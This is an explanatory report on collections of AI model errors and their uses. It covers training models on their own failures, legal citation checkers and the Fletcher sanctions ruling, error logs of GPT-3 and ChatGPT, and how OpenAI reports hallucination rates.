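Training on the original problem sets hurt Llama and Mathstral about as much as training on individual failures did, so the harm did not come from the failures in particular. This counts against Yu and colleagues' argument that individual failures are too specific to teach a general lesson.

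The original problem sets alone raised Qwen's score to 48.1%, so about 15 of the 25 points it gained required no knowledge of its errors.

Four of the six tests came from sources that had supplied none of the failures. On these, the average gain was 1.8 points for Llama, 0.6 for Mathstral and 27.3 for Qwen. One of the four has only 102 questions, so Mathstral's gain could easily be chance.

Training on artificial errors may not teach models to correct their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to detect and correct them. The models did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake after detecting it. The researchers attributed much of this to differences between the inserted mistakes and the models' own. If they are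 right, a log of one model's errors may be of little use for training another.

Corrections can also help without retraining. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested a system that answers doctors' questions from tables of clinical trial results. The system turned corrections to 299 answers into reusable rules, including 24 short programs for calculating values. To check that it had not just memorized the corrected answers, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so errors fell by about two fifths. However, the corrections came from an answer key, whereas working doctors would sometimes correct an answer wrongly or not at all.

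### Citation checkers

Charlotin used his register of court cases to develop PelAIkan, which checks the references in a document, and he links to sample reports from the register. In June 2026 users could check three documents a month for free or buy a plan, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Selling a checker gives Charlotin an interest in making the problem look large, although he has publicly played it down.

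He also tracks how legal technology companies advertise their products' accuracy. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports his finding that most companies overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Distrust of those companies could help him sell a checker, but his evidence is their published marketing, which others can examine.

Articles about competing products also cite his count. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026), about a checker from the company BriefCatch, gives his total as more than 1,000 cases. The tool marks citations green, yellow or red, and also checks whether quotations appear in the cited decision and whether the decision supports the lawyer's point.

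BriefCatch demonstrated a citation checker on a brief from a federal appeal over a credit report. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, had listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in that brief. Such a test can show that a checker finds known errors, but a brief full of errors provides little evidence of how often the checker wrongly flags genuine citations. Badalova and Mayr found that false alarms were common in the tools they tested.

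The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a free tool called Citation Lookup that finds the case a citation refers to. Its service for developers, launched in 2024, can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Hicks explains that these tools check only whether a case exists. The organization is also building a free tool to identify decisions that later courts have overturned, and more than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped build a test for it.

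Most of the false quotations in the *Fletcher* brief were attached to real cases, so checking that the cases existed would probably have missed the errors. In the Law Gazette, David Howorth of the document software company Avvoka calls invented citations the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't".

Charlotin attributes most of the fall in court cases during 2026 to better models and tools. To measure what checkers contribute, someone would have to compare filings by lawyers who use them with filings by similar lawyers who don't.

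### Court rules and advice to lawyers

In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined the lawyer $2,500 for failing to check AI-written text and giving misleading explanations when the court asked about it. Elrod cited Charlotin's register, which at the time listed 239 cases in which American lawyers had filed invented material.

Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The figure of 239 can't establish this, because a running total never falls unless the compiler removes entries. She also wrote that lawyers could no longer claim not to know the risk. The register is much better evidence for this point, because more than 200 public cases are ample warning regardless of how many AI-assisted briefs were accurate.

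The register did not prompt the Fifth Circuit to change its rules. Before the register existed, the court had proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 comments on the proposal argued that existing rules already required lawyers to file accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, Elrod again pointed to the court's existing powers to discipline lawyers.

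Others have used the register to warn lawyers. UNC Law Library reported that lawyers were responsible for about 40% of the American cases in June 2026, and urged readers not to assume that only people without legal training make this mistake. The American Bar Association's ABA Journal suggests that lawyers who use AI for research and drafting consider a citation checker, but warns that the costs can add up.

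### Arguments about typical use

Marcus and Davis compiled their log partly to counter enthusiastic press coverage. In their post, they complained that few people realized how "pervasive or broad in scope" ChatGPT's errors were. The log's entries range from arithmetic to biography, which supports the claim that the errors were broad in scope. It can't show that they were pervasive, because a log of errors doesn't measure what share of answers were wrong.

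Presenting only a model's failures can mislead readers about how often it fails, as an article by Davis and Marcus illustrates. Published in Technology Review in August 2020, it analyzed GPT-3's failures under a headline declaring that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Davis and Marcus (2022) later recounted in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that the tests they published alongside the article had produced about as many successes as failures. The full results showed this, but someone who read only the article might well have thought that GPT-3 failed far more often than it did on these prompts, which were chosen to be hard.

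Some people who collect failures also complain that the collections misrepresent ordinary use. OpenAI warns of this when it reports its results on flagged conversations. Charlotin plays down the problem he records, although Robert reports that Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months of his register. Elrod had used the same register to argue that the problem was serious and growing.

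### Companies' private records

OpenAI has published some results from conversations that users flagged, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations themselves.

The published figures are often relative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reported that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and that its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. GPT-5.5's responses were later 3% less likely to contain an error than GPT-5.4's. Outsiders can combine the two response figures only if they know that both comparisons used the same conversations and grading. In that case, GPT-5.5's responses would be about 20% less likely to contain an error than GPT-5.2's (0.82 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80).

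Even an exact rate can be hard to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post that announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The first copies listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra. A copy from later that afternoon listed 2%, and by the next day the rate was 4.2% again. The rate listed for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

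OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of how available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes were not unusual but wanted companies to report what had changed.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI had not published even the number of test items. The number matters because two runs on 200 items could easily give 4.2% and 2% by chance. With 5,000 items, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and a change in the model, settings or grading would be far more plausible.

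User feedback is also a noisy guide for the companies themselves. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfactory answer, which is not always false. Training on this feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

A private log also omits errors that users don't flag, and Potts and Sudhof found that most failures drew no complaint in the chat. A company would therefore have to grade a random sample of all its conversations to estimate how often its model is wrong.
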